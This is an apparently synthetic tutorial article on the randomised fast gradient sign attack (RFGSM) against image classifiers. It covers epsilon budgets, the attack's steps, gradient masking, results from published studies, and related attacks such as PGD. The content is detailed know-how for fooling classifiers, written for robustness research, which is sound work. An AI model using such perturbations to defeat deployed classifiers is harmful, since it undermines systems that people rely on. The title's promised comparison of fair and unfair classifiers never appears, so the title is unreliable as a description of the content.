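# The l-infinity RFGSM attack and its use in comparing the robustness of fair and unfair classifiers

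## Adversarial examples, the l-infinity norm and the budget epsilon

RFGSM, the randomised fast gradient sign method, attacks a trained classifier by making small changes to an input so that the classifier labels it wrongly. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as R+FGSM. The attack shifts every input value by a small random amount, then takes one step in the direction that increases the model's error. It never moves any value more than a fixed distance, epsilon, from its original value. Epsilon is called the attacker's budget. Other researchers have since used RFGSM to test whether a classifier trained to treat groups of people equally is easier to fool than one trained for accuracy alone. The answer depends heavily on how they define epsilon and how carefully they apply it in code.

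### Scores, loss and the input gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns k scores, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

Training uses a loss, L(h(x), y), a single number that measures how wrong the scores h(x) of a model h are when the true label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the true label's probability. The loss is about 0.11 if the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it 0.1.

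A gradient is a list of slopes. Training computes the slopes of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A gradient attack leaves the weights alone, computes the slopes with respect to the input, and adjusts the input to raise the loss, as described in a tutorial for the machine-learning library PyTorch. This input gradient has one entry for each input value. An entry of 2 means that raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02, at least close to x. The slope may be different further away, and RFGSM includes a random step because some models' slopes right at the data are a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

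Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an explanation of why tiny changes can matter in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its n inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude m and the attacker moves every input by epsilon in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by epsilon × m × n. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.03, the rise is about 4.6. A bigger image has more inputs, so the score rises more even though no input moves by more than epsilon. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them.

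### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

Broadly, an adversarial example is any input designed by an attacker to make a model err. In the narrower sense used in most research, and for RFGSM, the attacker starts with an input that the model classifies correctly and makes a small change that causes a wrong prediction. In the best-known case, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda, using a change too faint to see. They also drove a simple classifier of handwritten digits to an error rate of 99.9% with a much larger epsilon of 0.25, at which a person can still read the digits. The attacks here are untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success.

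RFGSM is ordinarily a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has access to the model itself and can compute its input gradient. Tramèr and colleagues formally define a white-box attacker as having the parameters, the architecture, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. In a transferred attack, an attacker without the parameters trains a substitute model, computes the perturbation on it, and hopes that the perturbation also fools the target. If the target returns its full scores to anyone who asks, the attacker can instead estimate the gradient from many queries and run RFGSM on the estimate.

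White-box attacks, which compute the perturbation on the target model itself, do more damage to ordinary models than attacks transferred from another model, but adversarial training can reverse this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class with the lowest score. On Inception v3, an undefended image classifier, the white-box attack produced an error rate of 69.6%, and transferred attacks produced at most 43.8%. On a version of Inception v3 trained on such attacks, the white-box error rate was 26.6%, while perturbations transferred from the related Inception v4 produced 36.3%. The defended model was therefore less robust than the white-box figure suggested, since the transferred attack produced misclassified inputs within the same budget that the white-box attack had missed.

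### A box around the input

"Small change" needs a definition before anyone can count successes. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of differences between the changed input and the original. Its l-infinity norm is the largest of those differences, ignoring sign:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|)

The attacker may use any δ whose l-infinity norm is at most epsilon. Each input value can therefore change by up to epsilon, however much the others change. The permitted inputs form a box centred on x, with sides of length two epsilon.

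The common alternative is the l2 norm, which measures straight-line distance, so the budget limits the combined change to all the values. For an input of two values, x = (0.5, 0.5), and a budget of 0.1, the l-infinity norm permits a square reaching from 0.4 to 0.6 in both directions. The l2 norm permits a disc of radius 0.1 that touches the square at the middle of each side. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies in both regions, but the corner (0.6, 0.6) lies only in the square because its straight-line distance from x is about 0.14.

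With two values the difference is slight, but it grows with the square root of d. In a 32 by 32 colour image, a corner of the box has a straight-line (l2) distance of about 55 epsilons from the centre, or 1.74 when epsilon is 8/255. An l2 budget of 1.74 would let the attacker change a single value from 0 to 1, whereas the box limits each change to 8/255 but lets the attacker change every value at once.

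The corners matter because the attacks move inputs towards them. If the loss were linear, the input with the highest loss in the box would be a corner, reached by moving every value up or down by the full epsilon according to the sign of its gradient entry, regardless of the entry's size. Suppose the gradient in the two-value example is (3, 1). Moving to the corner raises the loss by 0.4, whereas the best step within the disc raises it by 0.32 and mostly changes the first value.

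### How to read an epsilon

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an epsilon of 8/255 (0.0314), the most common setting for small colour images, lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps. Tramèr and colleagues used 16/256 (0.0625, or just under 16 steps) for photographs and 0.3 for handwritten digits.

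The size of an epsilon depends on the scale of the pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.007 for the panda, which they explained was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is 0.0039. In the same paper they used an epsilon of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, after preprocessing that left the data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. That epsilon is about a fifth of a standard deviation. It would equal about 25 brightness steps only if the pixel values were on a scale from 0 to 1.

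Preprocessing of this kind can lead an attacker to set the wrong budget without noticing. Many models expect standardised inputs, which are computed by subtracting the mean of the data from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the standardised value is a change of only 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255 in the image, so an attacker who meant to allow 8 brightness steps has allowed 2. The correct budget in standardised units is 8/255 divided by 0.25, or about 0.125. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, each needs its own conversion to allow the same change in the image.

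Epsilon can be applied correctly to standardised inputs in two ways. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of attacks on images of financial data, defines its budgets on the raw scale from 0 to 1 and converts them when the model takes standardised inputs. The code in a copy of PyTorch's *fgsm tutorial* instead restores the image to its original scale, applies the perturbation there and standardises the result again. It can reuse the gradient from the standardised data because the attack uses only the gradient's sign, which does not change when the gradient is divided by a positive number.

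A fourfold error in the budget can more than double the reported accuracy. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results for ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. After training on perturbed images, the network kept 62.1% accuracy at 2/255 and 28.4% at 8/255. Anyone who made the standardisation mistake would have reported roughly 62% as the accuracy at 8/255.

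Which of two models is more robust can depend on epsilon, so a comparison that doesn't state epsilon can mislead even when the units are right. The same tests included a network trained on the mildest perturbations that still cause an error. At an epsilon of 1/255 it did better than the other network, 72.8% to 68.3%, but at 8/255 it did worse, 23.0% to 28.4%.

### Clipping, and where to measure from

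The pixel values of a perturbed image must stay within the valid range, so programs clip them, replacing any value above the maximum with the maximum and any value below the minimum with the minimum. For example, if a value is 250 out of 255 and the attack adds 8, the result is clipped from 258 to 255, and the value changes by only 5. The attack can therefore only produce images in the part of the l-infinity box that lies inside the valid range.

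Clipping can only bring a value closer to the original, so the perturbation stays within the budget but can end up smaller than intended. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) describes this effect for random noise and offers a method that scales the noise so that it has the intended size after clipping. Perturbations shrink most on images with many extreme values. Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average handwritten digit are exactly 0 or 1, and each of those can move in only one direction. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures each perturbation after clipping and reports that size next to the nominal budget.

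A second kind of bookkeeping error is worse because it breaks the budget. The program has to measure epsilon from the original input, however many times the attack moves. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) examines a published attack that had reduced the accuracy of one of Fort's defences to almost zero. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and it could go as high as 160/255. The researchers who published the attack confirmed the error. With the budget enforced, Fort measured accuracy above 20%, a figure he calls preliminary. He tested a stronger version of the defence than the one originally attacked, so the bug does not account for the whole difference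 between this figure and the earlier near-zero accuracy.

### What epsilon leaves out

Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified the l-infinity norm by arguing that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore a perturbation that changes every pixel by less than that. The argument is good, but it only covers budgets below one brightness step, so it does not justify budgets of 8 or 16 steps.

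The usual justification for using the l-infinity norm on images is that people do not notice small changes, but the evidence for this is poor. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed photographs to 42 people, who increased a perturbation step by step until they could just see it. If the l-infinity norm matched perception, they would have stopped at the same size every time. On a picture of a cat, the median stopping point was 35 brightness steps when the change filled a small rectangle and 12 when it filled a large one. On a picture of a panda perturbed by a gradient sign attack, it was only about 4 steps per value. The participants could flip back to the original, which made them better at noticing changes than someone who sees only one image. Sen, Zhu and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks by pixel norms,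 half of those because earlier papers had.

Later studies report very different detection rates at 8/255, as one would expect if epsilon is the wrong measure of visibility. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* surveyed 330 people looking at photographs of birds and found that they spotted the perturbation more than 80% of the time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a detection rate of 27.4% at the same budget, for a different attack on different images. The second study also compared four attacks at 16/255, and participants detected one of them 84% of the time and another only about 30%. Since epsilon was the same, the difference must come from the pattern of the perturbation.

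A change inside the l-infinity box can even alter what the picture shows. Fort showed a lecture audience two images perturbed by at most 8/255, along with a short list of possible labels. Most of the audience took the house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images and a prompted audience are weak evidence for a general claim, but when people choose the same label as the model, it is odd to count the model's answer as a mistake.

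Real attackers have no reason to keep their changes within the budget epsilon. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers will notice the difference but won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that most research on defences against small perturbations describes no actual security problem. They criticise work that claims a security motive and leave aside studies that use perturbations to learn something else about a model.

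Tramèr and colleagues, who introduced RFGSM, write that l-infinity robustness is "of course not an end-goal for secure ML". To demonstrate this, they took two digit classifiers that withstand l-infinity attacks well, rotated each digit by 20 degrees and then ran an ordinary iterated gradient attack with an epsilon of 0.3. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error. Rotation and attack together reduced accuracy to 65%, and when they also flipped five random pixels in each image, it fell below 50%.

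## How RFGSM builds a perturbation, and why the random step helps

An attacker with a budget epsilon wants the highest-loss input inside the l-infinity box. Checking every candidate is infeasible, since the box around a 32 by 32 colour photograph has 2^3072 corners. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, replaces the search with one gradient and one step. RFGSM takes a random step before computing the gradient. This makes the attack weaker if the loss is linear, but can make it much stronger if the loss curves sharply near the data.

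### FGSM as the best step on a linear loss

Let g be the input gradient at the original input x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker can only influence the sum. The l-infinity norm limits each δᵢ on its own, so the attacker can choose each one separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size epsilon and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. Doing this for every value gives the FGSM perturbation:

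δ = ε · sign(g)

The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The loss rises by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ = |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d| is the l1 norm of the gradient.

For some models, FGSM finds the worst input in the box despite its approximation. Logistic regression is one such model. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs and turns it into a probability, so the direction that raises its loss is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed by FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25.

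Neural networks come with no such guarantee. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, show that FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the box. A weaker condition, that no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the box, is also enough, because the loss then keeps rising along every coordinate until the corner that FGSM picks. FGSM can therefore miss the worst perturbation only if some entry of the gradient has a different sign at x than elsewhere in the box.

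### The four steps of RFGSM

RFGSM has two settings, the budget epsilon and the size of the random step, alpha, which must be smaller than epsilon. Tramèr and colleagues define the attack as follows, with clipping as the last step:

1. Draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero for each input value, keep only its sign, and move the value by alpha in that direction: x′ = x + α · sign(noise).
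2. Compute the gradient g′ of the loss at x′, using the true label.
3. Move every value by the rest of the budget in the direction of that gradient: x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(g′).
4. Clip x″ to the valid range of pixel values.

Because the attack keeps only the sign of the normally distributed noise, the random step is equally likely to raise or lower each input value by alpha. The point x′ is therefore always a corner of a smaller box, with sides of length two alpha, centered on the original input. RFGSM computes a single gradient, as FGSM does, so the two attacks require almost the same amount of computation.

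The perturbation stays within the budget because the two step sizes add up to ε. Each value moves up or down by α, then up or down by ε − α. If both steps go in the same direction, the total change is α + (ε − α) = ε. If they go in opposite directions, the net change is ε − 2α in the direction of the gradient step. Neither change can exceed ε in size, and clipping does not enlarge either.

The random step weakens the attack on any value where its sign disagrees with the gradient's. With alpha at half of epsilon, the setting that Tramèr and colleagues used for photographs, the two steps then cancel and the value ends where it started. If the random signs are unrelated to the gradient's signs, they disagree for about half of the values, so RFGSM leaves roughly 1,536 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image unchanged. FGSM moves all of them by the full epsilon, apart from any with a gradient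 of exactly zero. A larger alpha is worse, because the values where the signs disagree end up on the wrong side of their original positions.

### Why the random step wastes budget on a linear loss

This example uses a linear loss with four inputs, the gradient g = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1, −0.2), an epsilon of 0.1 and an alpha of 0.05. FGSM perturbs the input by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Since the l1 norm of g is 1.6, this raises the loss by 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, the largest increase possible when no input changes by more than 0.1.

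Suppose RFGSM draws the random signs (+, +, −, −). The random step is (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05), and it changes the loss by 0.04 − 0.025 − 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.02. On a linear loss the gradient at x′ is the same as at x, so the second step is (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) and adds 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08. The total perturbation is (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1), with a rise of 0.10. Other draws give other results:

| Random signs | Total perturbation | Rise in the loss |
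|---|---|---|
| (+, −, +, −) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.16 |
| (+, +, −, −) | (0.1, 0, 0, −0.1) | 0.10 |
| (−, −, +, +) | (0, −0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.06 |
| (−, +, −, +) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Only the first of these, which has a 1 in 16 chance, equals FGSM. Over all 16 possible draws, the random step raises the loss as often as it lowers it by the same amount, so its average contribution is zero. The average rise in loss therefore comes from the gradient step alone and is (ε − α)‖g‖₁, which is 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08 here. Using half of the budget for the random step has halved the average rise.

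With more inputs, lucky draws become too rare to matter. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a small image had the same size, RFGSM would achieve 50% of FGSM's gain on average, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, and a draw would almost never match every sign of the gradient.

Goodfellow and colleagues had made the same point about random noise in training. Its expected effect on a weighted sum is zero, so it rarely produces a difficult input. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits with every pixel moved by epsilon in a random direction. It misclassified 86.2% of FGSM inputs, only slightly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM inputs reduced this to 17.9%.

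On a linear loss, RFGSM is weaker than FGSM on average and at best equals it. If RFGSM beats FGSM on a real network, that network's loss must be curved inside the box.

### How a curved loss reverses the order

A single input is enough to show the reversal. Suppose that moving it by δ changes the loss by

L(δ) = −0.1δ + 100δ³

with epsilon at 0.1 and alpha at 0.05 as before. At the original input, δ = 0, the slope is −0.1. The slope there suggests that lowering the input will raise the loss, so FGSM moves the input to −0.1. The cubic term has taken over by then, and the loss has fallen by 0.09. FGSM has made the input easier to classify. The best choice would have been the other end of the box, where the loss is 0.09 higher.

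RFGSM first moves to +0.05 or −0.05. The slope, −0.1 + 300δ², is +0.65 at both points, so the gradient step adds 0.05 in either case. Starting from +0.05, it ends at +0.1 and raises the loss by 0.09, the maximum. Starting from −0.05, it returns to zero and leaves the loss unchanged. RFGSM therefore raises the loss by 0.045 on average, whereas FGSM lowers it by 0.09.

The slope is misleading only within about 0.018 of the original input, and the random step helps by moving the attack out of that region. A shorter FGSM step would not work as well. A step of 0.05 still lowers the loss by 0.0075, and the best step in that direction, about 0.018, raises it by only 0.0012.

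The size of alpha matters in both directions, as the same example shows:

| Alpha | Change in the loss after a random step up | Change in the loss after a random step down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FGSM) | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.01 | −0.043 | −0.09 |
| 0.02 | +0.09 | +0.016 |
| 0.05 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 0.09 | +0.09 | −0.043 |

With an alpha of 0.01, the attack is still inside the misleading region when it computes the gradient. With an alpha of 0.09, the gradient is right, but only 0.01 of the 0.1 budget is left for the gradient step. The best alpha depends on how wide the misleading region is, which the attacker doesn't usually know, and setting alpha to half of epsilon is a convention.

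### What repeated draws add

Because RFGSM is random, the attacker can run it several times on the same input and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. In the one-dimensional example, each draw has an even chance of reaching the maximum, so the probability that at least one of five draws reaches it is 31/32, or about 97%. Each draw requires computing one gradient. Repeating FGSM on an ordinary network doesn't help, because the same input gives the same perturbation every time.

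Repeating the attack with new random draws helps more when its success on a given image varies from draw to draw. Suppose a single draw fools a classifier on half of the test images. If each draw has an independent 50% chance of fooling the classifier on any image, at least one of five draws will succeed on about 97% of the images. If every draw succeeds on the same half of the images, five draws will still fool the classifier on only 50%. These cases can't be distinguished by the success rate of one draw, and an error rate from one draw is not comparable with an error rate from the best of ten.

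In practice, the gain from more random starts can be tiny. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack image classifiers that had gone through single-step adversarial training. PGD takes many small gradient steps and brings the result back into the box after each. Going from one random start to ten lowered the accuracy of one classifier from 43.46% to 43.43%, and that of another, tested with a larger budget, from 30.28% to 30.18%. RFGSM probably depends more on the random start, because it takes only one gradient step, while PGD can correct a poor start with its later steps.

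### How training produces misleading gradients

RFGSM was a response to a failure of adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. Ideally, each training step would use the perturbation in the box that gives the highest loss. Finding it takes too much computation for large networks, so researchers used one-step attacks such as FGSM and trained the network to have a low loss on the resulting inputs.

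Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this objective has two different solutions. In one, the network is robust because no input in the box has a high loss, including the FGSM input. In the other, which is an example of gradient masking, inputs with a high loss still exist, but the gradient at x no longer leads to them. The network's weights determine both its predictions and the gradient that produces its training examples, so training can lower the loss by making the attack worse. The training loss looks the same in both cases.

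Tramèr and colleagues tested Inception v3, the image classifier from the previous section, and the version of it trained on one-step attacks. Using 1,000 test photographs, they compared the loss after one step with the loss after an iterated attack, which served as an estimate of the maximum loss. The single step reached 19% of the iterated attack's loss on the standard network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The iterated attack may miss the maximum, so the single step's true percentages of the maximum loss could be lower.

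They also measured the cosine of the angle between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. It fell from 0.13 on the standard network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The average size of the gradient was larger in the adversarially trained network, at 0.17 against 0.10, so the cause was gradients pointing in the wrong direction, not a flat loss around the data.

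In the most telling test, Tramèr and colleagues transferred one-step perturbations to a third network, an ordinary Inception v4. Its error rate was 39.2% on perturbations computed on the standard Inception v3, but only 31.1% on those computed on the adversarially trained version. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the perturbations computed on Inception v3. If it had only made the network better at withstanding a certain kind of perturbation, those computed on it should have worked just as well against Inception v4.

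A much smaller network shows how the gradient can change so much over such a short distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used FGSM inputs to train an image classifier with one layer of four filters. During training, one filter became an edge detector, a pattern that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights grew much larger than the others'. On a clean image, this filter's outputs were mostly negative. The network ignores negative outputs, so the filter had little influence on the gradient. A little random noise made nearly half of the outputs positive, and the filter then changed the gradient's direction. When they set the filter to zero, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the same effect in deep networks.

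### The 2017 measurements of attack strength

To test the random step, Tramèr and colleagues ran one-step attacks with and without it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They set epsilon to 16/256 and alpha to half of that. The table gives the top-1 error, the share of images for which the class with the highest score is wrong:

| Classifier | Error without the random step | Error with the random step |
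|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 70.5% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images. The attack raises this error rate by less than five points without the random step and by more than 40 with it, using the same budget and the same number of gradients. The random step also changes the order of the classifiers. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is at most about one point, so chance cannot explain the difference in error rates.

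These figures are for a variant of RFGSM that aims at the least likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest score on the clean image. The variant computes the loss as if that class were the true label and steps against the gradient, to make the class more likely:

x″ = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(gradient at x′ of the loss for the least likely class)

The attack targets the least likely class, but any wrong label counts as a success. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this target for data with many similar classes, because the least likely class is usually very different from the true one. A successful attack might make the classifier label a dog as an aeroplane.

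Avoiding the true label also helps prevent label leaking, in which a network trained on perturbed images learns to infer the label from the perturbation. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that one network trained on FGSM inputs had an accuracy of 76.6% on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on images perturbed by FGSM. The network could do better on the perturbed images because FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation. The paper recommends against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label, and suggests using the model's own prediction instead. RFGSM in its basic form also uses the true label, so the warning is relevant to any model trained on such attacks.

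In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues tested RFGSM itself on handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.3. They used five classifiers with ordinary training and five trained on FGSM inputs. The random step sharply raised the error of four of the five adversarially trained classifiers, from 2.2% to 14.8%, from 3.7% to 17.1%, from 4.3% to 40.6% and from 25.5% to 47.5%. The fifth classifier's error barely changed, from 11.6% to 11.1%. That network randomly deleted a fifth of its input values during training. The network whose error rose to 40.6% had the same design without the deletion, so the deletion apparently prevented the masking.

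The case for the random step is weaker on models with ordinary training. It raised the error of all three photograph classifiers trained this way, by 5.6 to 10.4 points. Of the five digit classifiers, it raised the error of three (by 5.0, 3.0 and 1.0 points), left one unchanged and lowered the error of one by 1.6 points. The digit results therefore don't support Tramèr and colleagues' claim that RFGSM "significantly outperforms" FGSM even on models without adversarial training.

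It is also unclear why the random step helped on the ordinary photograph classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data. But RFGSM's gradient step is also only half as long as FGSM's, and a shorter step stays closer to the region where its gradient is accurate. Testing a one-step attack of length ε − α from the original image would separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one. Its third attack takes two gradient steps, and it did better than RFGSM on four of the five networks. The exception was the adversarially trained Inception v3, where taking a random first step produced an error of 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for a first step along the gradient.

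### Where the random step hurts

The random step weakens the attack when the attacker has to compute perturbations on a substitute model. When Tramèr and colleagues transferred perturbations from Inception v4 to the adversarially trained Inception v3, adding the random step lowered the error from 36.3% to 31.4%. From the adversarially trained Inception v3 to Inception v4, it lowered the error from 31.1% to 23.2%. This is probably because the substitute and the target share the broad direction in which the loss rises, but not the small irregularities around each image. Against the target, the random step would then mostly waste its share of the perturbation budget, as it does on a linear loss.

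The random step also explains why, in the previous section, perturbations transferred from other models did more damage to the adversarially trained Inception v3 than a white-box attack on the model itself. With the random step, the white-box attack reaches 64.8%, well above every transferred attack in these one-step tests. The white-box attacker's extra information became useful once the attacker computed the gradient a short distance away from the image.

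A model can learn to defeat RFGSM in the same way as FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on RFGSM inputs for 100 passes through the training data. It classified more than 90% of RFGSM inputs correctly, but only 18.0% of inputs from PGD with 20 steps. Testing it with RFGSM alone would have made it look robust. The random step helps RFGSM get past misleading gradients at the data point itself, but the attack can still fail if the gradients also mislead where the step lands.

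### Later findings on random starts

Researchers after 2017 have mostly studied whether a random start makes one-step attacks good enough for training, and their work has also clarified what the random step does. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps and ten random starts. Accuracy under attack was 0.00% after training on plain FGSM and 44.01% when the training attack started from a random point anywhere in the box. With the random start, a gradient step of 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.00%.

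In catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this in a network trained on FGSM. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Over the same epoch, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box fell from 0.95 to 0.05. This is an example of gradient masking. The loss was nearly linear before the collapse, so taking a random step before computing the gradient would have helped RFGSM little, but afterward the gradient at the image was almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the box.

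Researchers dispute why the random start helps in training. Wong and colleagues argued that the training examples must cover the whole box, and that the original RFGSM failed because it changes each value by either zero or the full epsilon. (It does so when alpha is half of epsilon.) Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner of the box. The networks were 50.64% accurate under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so they did not need examples from the interior.

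Their own explanation is that a random start makes perturbations shorter on average, and that the linear approximation is more accurate for short perturbations. At the settings of Wong and colleagues, the average straight-line length matches that of an FGSM perturbation with a step of about 7/255. Training on FGSM with that step and no randomness gave an accuracy of 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step of 8/255. All three figures come from training runs stopped before a collapse could lower the accuracy.

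This is good evidence that randomness is not essential in training, at least for this network and budget. Other work supports this. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained on FGSM without a random start stayed robust if training switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) reports 45.2% accuracy under PGD and presents this as a challenge to the belief that each training step needs fresh randomness. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) uses the same random step as RFGSM, a shift of plus or minus half of epsilon for each value, and finds it competitive when the gradient step has a suitable size. The random step itself is therefore unlikely to be the reason training on RFGSM failed in 2017.

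The random step may still be useful in an attack. During training, a shorter step can keep the gradients from becoming misleading, but an attacker works with a model that is already trained. If that model's gradients are already misleading at the data, a shorter step along the same gradient still goes the wrong way, as in the one-dimensional example.

A random start in training also does not guarantee that a model's gradients can be trusted afterwards. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020)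 report that networks trained with the random start of Wong and colleagues often withstood gradient attacks but had no robustness against an attack that uses no gradients. Even PGD would overstate the robustness of such a network, and RFGSM, which uses a single gradient, could hardly do better.

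## RFGSM, its close relatives and the programs that bear its name

RFGSM belongs to a family of attacks that move input values along the sign of the loss gradient, inside the same l-infinity box. They differ in where they start, how many gradients they compute and how far they move after each one. A researcher who reports only the name RFGSM leaves it unclear which attack produced the result, because one program with that name computes a single gradient, another computes ten by default, and a third computes the gradient before it adds the noise.

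### Five attacks on the same box

The table compares RFGSM, as Tramèr and colleagues defined it in 2017, with the four attacks most easily confused with it. The entries for those four follow the formulas in *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a paper on a PyTorch library of attacks.

| Attack | Start point | Gradients | Size of each gradient step | Projection into the epsilon box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original input | 1 | ε | Not needed |
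| RFGSM (2017) | Original input, with every value shifted up or down by α | 1 | ε − α | Not needed, as the two steps add up to at most ε |
| "Fast" FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | Uniformly random point in the box | 1 | Larger than ε, such as 10/255 for an ε of 8/255 | After the step |
| Basic iterative method | Original input | Several | α, smaller than ε | After every step |
| PGD with a random start | Uniformly random point in the box | Several | α | After every step |

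The basic iterative method comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, the 2016 paper that also introduced the least likely class as a target. It repeats a short FGSM step and computes a new gradient each time:

x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α · sign(g_t))

Here g_t is the gradient at the current point x_t, and the clip keeps every value within ε of its original. There have to be enough steps for a value to reach the edge of that range. If the user does not choose a number, an early version of Kim's library, quoted in Snyk's *How to use the torchattacks.torchattacks.IFGSM function in torchattacks*, uses the smaller of 255ε + 4 and 1.25 × 255ε. This gives 5 steps for an ε of 4/255, 10 for 8/255 and 20 for 16/255. With the default step size of 1/255, a value can reach the edge in four fifths of these steps.

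PGD uses the same loop but starts from a random point. Its projection replaces a point outside the box with the nearest point inside, which for an l-infinity box is the same as clipping each value separately. PGD without the random start is therefore identical to the basic iterative method. Kim's example of PGD turns off the random start.

A random start can matter even for an attack that takes many gradient steps. An example is the one-dimensional loss from the previous section, L(δ) = −0.1δ + 100δ³, with an epsilon of 0.1 and steps of 0.025. The basic iterative method starts at zero and moves to −0.025, where the slope has the opposite sign, so the next step returns it to zero. It alternates between these two points until it runs out of steps. PGD starts at a random point and reaches the highest loss, at +0.1, if that point is above about 0.018, which happens 41% of the time. From any other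 start, it gets stuck around a much lower peak on the other side of zero.

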